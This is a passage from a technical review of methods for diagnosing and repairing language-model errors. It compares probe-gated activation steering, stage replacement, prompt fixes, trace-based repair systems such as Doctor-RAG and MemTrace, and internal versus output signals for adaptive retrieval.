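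The same change in behaviour can correct an error, replace it with another, or introduce a new one. Suppose steering makes a model ask for more information instead of calling a flight-search tool. If the user forgot to name the departure city, this corrects the error. If the user wants something the tool can't provide, the model should have declined, so steering has replaced one error with another. If the request was complete, steering has changed a correct decision into an error.

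Most of the damage came from misdiagnosing which decisions were wrong. A probe that triggered steering only on errors would have avoided all 52 broken decisions and nearly doubled the net gain. Raising the probe's confidence threshold didn't help much, since even at 0.9 steering broke more than half of the correct decisions it was applied to. Leaving out the probe was worse still, turning a net gain of 62 into a net loss of 32 in a separate run on the same model.

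The vectors carried useful information in some models but not in others. On Phi-3.5-mini, a random vector of the same size gained 14 decisions, and a vector computed for a different kind of error lost 17. On Mistral-7B, the chosen vector gained only 12, while random ones gained 29 on average. Without that control, the 12 would have looked like a small success. A probe's accuracy also did not show which layer to steer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's AUROC stayed near 0.96 from layer 16 to layer 22, but the net gain from steering was 13 at layer 16 and 46 at layer 20.

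### What a claim of repair has to count

Li and Li chose the method and the standard of success for three newer tests in advance. They used steering to target one kind of error, in which the model calls a tool when it should decline.

| Model | Errors of this kind | Became right | Became another error | Right decisions broken, of those touched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87 | 38 | 14 | 0 of 6 |
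| Qwen3-4B | 124 | 37 | 27 | 1 of 50 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96 | 17 | 10 | 1 of 11 |

In all three models, the chosen vector did better than each of 59 random ones. But only Qwen3-8B met the full standard, which required, among other things, clear evidence that more than half of the changed errors became correct answers. The observed share was 73% for Qwen3-8B and 58% for Qwen3-4B. With 64 changed errors, the true share for Qwen3-4B could plausibly be between 46% and 70%. Li and Li calculate that about 30 changed errors are usually enough to show that a true share of 73% is above half, but about 245 are needed if the true share is 58%.

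They also compared steering with a much simpler repair, which adds a fixed amount to the model's score for an action without changing its internal states. On Qwen3-8B, this repair corrected 37 errors, turned 21 into other errors and made two right decisions wrong. On Qwen3-4B, it corrected more errors than steering (44 against 37) but also made more right decisions wrong (six against one). None of the direct comparisons found a significant difference, so these data don't show that changing the internal states is better than adjusting the output.

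To show that a repair is safe, researchers must test it on enough right decisions that it could have broken. If steering broke 5% of the right decisions it touched, the chance of seeing none broken among n of them would be 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when n reaches 59. Researchers therefore need at least 59 touched decisions with none broken, or 93 with one broken, to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. None of the three tests comes close to meeting this requirement. Qwen3-8B met the standard because steering broke none of its 211 right decisions, but steering touched only six of them. Based on those six, the true rate could be as high as 39%.

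## Is looking inside better than cheaper ways to choose a fix?

In Li and Li's tests, adding a fixed amount to a model's output scores worked about as well as steering its internal states. Simpler methods that don't require access to activations may also work as well as internal diagnosis for choosing a fix. An engineer can sample several answers, change one part of the prompt or pipeline, read the model's written reasoning, or try the easiest fix first. Internal diagnosis is therefore worth doing only if it leads to better choices or reaches them faster.

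### Replacing one stage at a time

Between a question and its answer, a system splits the text into tokens, computes scores, picks a token and adds it to the text so far. A RAG system also runs a search. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, proposes to test such stages by replacing one of them and rerunning everything after it. If this changes the error rate, the system is sensitive to that stage:

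stage sensitivity = error rate with the original stage − error rate with the stage replaced

Both rates are averages over the same questions, and over repeated runs if the model picks tokens at random. Suppose a RAG system gets 40% of questions wrong. A better search engine alone lowers this to 25%, and a larger model alone lowers it to 22%. The sensitivity is then 15 points for the search engine and 18 for the model.

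Neither drop proves that the replaced stage was the only cause. Suppose the page about Manchester clubs omits Oasis and the model can't recall the band unaided. Either a better page or a model with better recall would correct the answer. Such errors count towards both figures, so adding 15 and 18 would count them twice. Replacing a faulty stage can also have no effect. If the page omits Oasis and the model would ignore even a better page, replacing the search engine alone won't correct the answer.

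Replacing an early stage also changes everything after it. Boman discusses models that miscount the letters in a word, an error that some researchers link to tokenization. Putting spaces between the letters may help, but an improvement wouldn't show that the original tokens had left the model without information about the letters. The count for a word is the sum of the counts for its tokens, so a model could in principle learn each token's count and add the counts. A better test would give the model a correct spelling of the word in one run and a corrupted spelling in another. Boman has not yet reported any experiments.

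An engineer choosing a fix often doesn't need to know the unique cause of the errors. If the engineer could actually make the replacement, the drop in errors is its net benefit. The drop is a poor guide if the replacement relies on something unavailable in practice, such as a page chosen because it contains the right answer.

### A repeated question with two causes

Zavattari and colleagues found a case where a simple test made internal diagnosis unnecessary. Before they studied needless questions, they noticed that agents often asked a reasonable question, got an answer, and then asked again instead of acting. Three models did this in 45% to 67% of episodes.

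The fault was in the software around the model. At the second step, the prompt left out the agent's earlier question, so the agent had no record of asking it. When the team added the question to the prompt, the repeated questions disappeared in both models they tested, Qwen2.5-3B and gemma-2-2b. Fine-tuning might also have removed them, but it could have taught the models never to ask twice, even when they had good reason to.

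The behaviour later returned for a different reason. When the team fine-tuned all of Qwen's layers to stop it asking needless questions, the model began to repeat answered questions in 9 to 15 of 100 episodes, depending on the run. The prompt now included the earlier question, so the cause was in the weights. Both causes produced the same behaviour, but changing one line of the prompt could distinguish them.

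From this, Zavattari and colleagues suggest an order in which to try fixes:

1. Change the structure of the prompt, for example by including missing history.
2. Add an instruction.
3. Steer the model only when a gate detects the fault.
4. Edit the weights.

Each step takes less work and is easier to undo than the next. For needless questions, the instruction failed and gated steering worked, so following this order would have wasted only the test of an instruction. But the order works only if someone can check each result, which the team could do because it had a rule that labelled every episode. The team hasn't compared this order with other ways of choosing a fix. They hope some measurement will eventually show which step to start from, and an internal diagnosis would be valuable if it could do that reliably.

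### Matching repairs to a written record

Agents that search in several steps leave a record of their reasoning, queries and documents. *Doctor-RAG* uses a small model, trained on labels from the larger Qwen3.5-Plus, to identify the type of error and the first faulty step from this record. The system keeps everything before that step and applies the repair for that type of error. The table shows how often the repairs worked when the small model's diagnosis matched the larger model's and when it didn't.

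| Error | Repair | Repaired, diagnoses match | Repaired, diagnoses differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer in the wrong format | Reword the answer | 41.3% | 11.1% |
| Wrong reasoning from sufficient documents | Reason again from that step | 26.5% | 15.8% |
| Good query, missing documents | Rephrase the query and fetch more | 17.7% | 12.2% |
| Misdirected query | Make a new plan and search again | 16.5% | 7.2% |
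| All | | 22.1% | 10.5% |

With Qwen3-8B running three kinds of agent, these repairs corrected an average of 21% of failures, compared with 13% for starting over. They also took less than half as long, including the time for diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis may be slightly worse than none, though cases that are hard to diagnose may also be hard to repair.

The study also tried one generic repair for every type of error. On MuSiQue, this lowered the share of failures repaired from 11.4% to 6.3%. The paper's text reports a loss of 7 to 11 points across datasets, which is inconsistent with that 5.1-point drop. The result is still some of the better evidence that sorting errors helps, and the sorting uses no internal states. However, the drop doesn't exactly measure the value of diagnosis, because the generic repair may not have been the best single repair available.

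Some of the gain is also less useful than it looks. In the first row of the table, the original answer was already right and failed only because the test required an exact match. The experiments applied repairs only to answers that had failed this test. In a live system, the wrong answers aren't identified in advance, so repairs would sometimes be applied to right ones.

*MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) diagnoses errors in systems that store notes from past conversations. These errors can start long before anyone notices them, for example when an update overwrites a user's preference. The method records every operation and what it read and wrote. An AI agent then follows the relevant information forward from the original messages. It looks for the earliest faulty operation whose correction would have led to a right answer, assuming all later operations worked perfectly. When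 an error has several possible causes, choosing the earliest is only a convention.

On 160 human-labelled failures, the method with GPT-5.4 identified the right type of error in 54% and the exact operation in 38%. A variant that searches the record by keyword identified the exact operation in 46% while using about a sixth as many tokens. Giving GPT-5.4 the log to read all at once identified the type of error nearly as often (52%) but the exact operation much less often (19%).

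Even an unreliable diagnosis helped with repair. In one memory system, Mem0, Deng and colleagues rewrote only the prompts of the operations that their method identified as faulty. After three rounds, the system's score on questions about long conversations rose from 59.1% to 66.7%. Rewriting prompts without the diagnosis lowered it to 44.7%. The useful gain is the 7.6 points over the original system, because an engineer would discard a rewrite that made the system worse. Locating the fault probably helps here because engineers can change each operation's prompt separately. Like Doctor-RAG, the method relies on knowing the right answer.

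### When the written reasoning does not determine the answer

A query in an agent's record determined which documents the search returned, but a sentence in a model's reasoning may not have affected its answer. Bao and Carpuat (2026) tested this in *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* with two models that reason before translating from English. In one trace, Qwen3-8B chose the Spanish word for a pen nib to translate a chick's "down", and the mistake appeared in the translation.

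GPT-5.2 judged each trace five times, and the researchers kept the errors flagged in at least three of those judgments. By this measure, 73% of Qwen3-8B's traces and 80% of Ministral-3-8B's contained an error. The researchers then edited the flagged sentence, put the edited trace into the prompt and had the model translate again without further thinking.

Removing the flagged sentence resolved under 7% of the flagged issues in Qwen3-8B but 41% to 60% in Ministral-3-8B, and so did adding a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". The traces looked about equally faulty in both models, so reading them would not have revealed this difference. An engineer could find it by trying the edits on a few examples. Removing unflagged sentences as well could have shown how much of Ministral's improvement came from correcting errors rather than from any change to the trace.

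Stronger edits worked better on Qwen3-8B but had drawbacks. Removing the faulty sentence and letting the model rewrite the rest of its reasoning resolved 50% to 63% of the issues, but an automatic measure of translation quality fell, with drops of up to 0.16 in Japanese. Reasoning that the model wrote after seeing a reference translation resolved 72% to 84%, but an engineer who already had a reference translation wouldn't need the model to produce one.

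The diagnosis was also more accurate for some languages than others. Bilingual annotators confirmed 93% of the flagged errors for Urdu but only 50% for Spanish, where the judge often flagged reasonable choices. Poor diagnosis can help explain why small edits did little for Qwen's Spanish translations, but not why the same edits resolved under 1% of the flagged errors in Urdu, where nearly all were real.

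### Deciding when to retrieve

Adaptive retrieval fetches documents only when a signal suggests the model needs them. The signal can come from the model's outputs or its internal states, which allows a direct comparison of the two. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 methods with Llama-3.1-8B on 500 questions from each of six datasets.

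One of them, SeaKR, estimates uncertainty from internal states. A much simpler method, mean entropy, measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, averaged over its answer. The table shows how well each method predicted when the model would be wrong without documents, and how many times each ran the model per question. Questions in the last three datasets require several steps.

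| Dataset | SeaKR, AUROC | Mean entropy, AUROC | SeaKR, model calls | Mean entropy, model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.64 | 0.62 | 14.6 | 1.9 |
| SQuAD | 0.77 | 0.74 | 14.6 | 2.0 |
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.72 | 14.6 | 1.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.37 | 0.68 | 12.3 | 1.9 |
| HotpotQA | 0.55 | 0.70 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| MuSiQue | 0.56 | 0.64 | 12.3 | 2.0 |

The internal signal was slightly better on simple questions and clearly worse on multi-step ones, but its small advantage didn't lead to better answers. On Natural Questions, SeaKR got 40.6% right, compared with 49.8% for mean entropy and 49.6% for retrieving every time. SeaKR averaged exactly one search per question on all three simple datasets, and its decisions were as accurate as those of a system that always retrieves. It seems to have ranked the questions well but never skipped a search. On HotpotQA, it did slightly better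 than mean entropy (42.4% against 41.0%) but searched almost twice as often.

Comparing the wording of several sampled answers did about as well as mean entropy, with 51.2% right on Natural Questions. This method needs only text, so it would work with a closed model. However, the reported number of model calls seems to leave out the extra samples, so the true number would be higher.

Even a cheap output signal may not be worth using. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, let Qwen3 models answer first without documents and retrieved passages only when the model's confidence was low. They compared this with policies that ignore the question, such as always reading one passage. They also proved how much a perfect choice between no passages and a fixed number could add to the better of the two policies:

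largest gain = min(share of answers that passages correct, share that they spoil)

This is the value of diagnosis for two fixes, and it explains the result from Pandey's data. Passages from an ordinary search corrected 6.5% of all answers and spoiled 9.5%, so choosing perfectly when to use them gained 6.5 points.

When each question came with its own small pool of passages, which usually contained the answer, reading five of them turned only 2% to 4% of answers from right to wrong, so skipping retrieval could gain little. When the passages came from a search over 3.5 million Wikipedia passages, retrieval corrected 14.7% of Qwen3-8B's TriviaQA answers and turned 13.2% from right to wrong. In that setting, using the confidence signal raised accuracy by 5.1 points over the best simple policy, with both limited to an average of two passages per question.

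The signal also takes time, because the model has to write a first answer to every question. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, that answer took 107 milliseconds on average, while retrieving one Wikipedia passage and answering from it took 132. When Dong and colleagues allowed the simple policies the same total time, confidence still beat them in three of seven settings, by 1.0 to 4.4 points at the two-passage limit. It did worse in the other four.

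### Where internal evidence has an advantage

An internal signal could remove the need to generate that first answer. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) notes that a probe typically needs just one pass through the model, whereas sampling needs many. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) uses an internal measure of the model's confidence, taken before it generates any tokens. The paper reports that this measure was better than a range of baselines at identifying which questions a model could answer, and much faster than methods that need an answer first.

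In Dong and colleagues' timings on TriviaQA, choosing between no passages and five Wikipedia passages saved time only if the model skipped retrieval for more than 53% of questions. If an internal check took 27 milliseconds, about as long as generating one token, the break-even point would fall to about 29%. Some internal methods take longer, such as SeaKR, which makes 14.6 model calls.

A trained probe can also be used without knowing the right answer, unlike Doctor-RAG, MemTrace or sorting questions by how many of five samples are correct. Output confidence has the same advantage, so it is a stronger alternative to probing than those methods are. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) compared several methods for predicting when a model's answers to physics problems are sensitive to shortcuts.

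| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.76 |
| Entropy, fitted to the task | 0.73 |
| Asking two versions of a question | 0.67 |
| Classifier that reads the written reasoning | 0.60 |
| Another language model as judge | 0.48 |

The probe clearly did better than reading the reasoning, but its lead over entropy could easily be due to chance, since the test had only 135 groups of problems. An engineer who can get token probabilities may therefore gain little from probing the hidden states.

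Internal states are more promising when different causes produce the same output. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that standard uncertainty measures may not rise when the documents contradict the model's answer. Missing knowledge and conflicting sources need different fixes, and a single confidence score can't show which problem is present. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* found that hidden states early in the reasoning added little to predictions across questions once the baseline included each question's difficulty. But they could still separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, which difficulty can't do because it is the same for both answers.

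An internal probe may only detect information that is already visible in the prompt. Zavattari and colleagues' probes predicted almost perfectly whether an agent would ask a needless question, but on Qwen, a classifier that used only the words and items in the prompt reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99. The probe for ambiguity added information about the cause, but it has not yet predicted the best fix.

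People outside the company that runs a closed model can't use any of these probes. For this reason, *Fast or Better?* (2025) calls adaptive retrieval methods that read internal states impractical for many applications. Outside users can still change the prompt, replace the documents and compare repeated answers. The company could also run a probe and return its score with each answer, which would give users the diagnosis without the weights.
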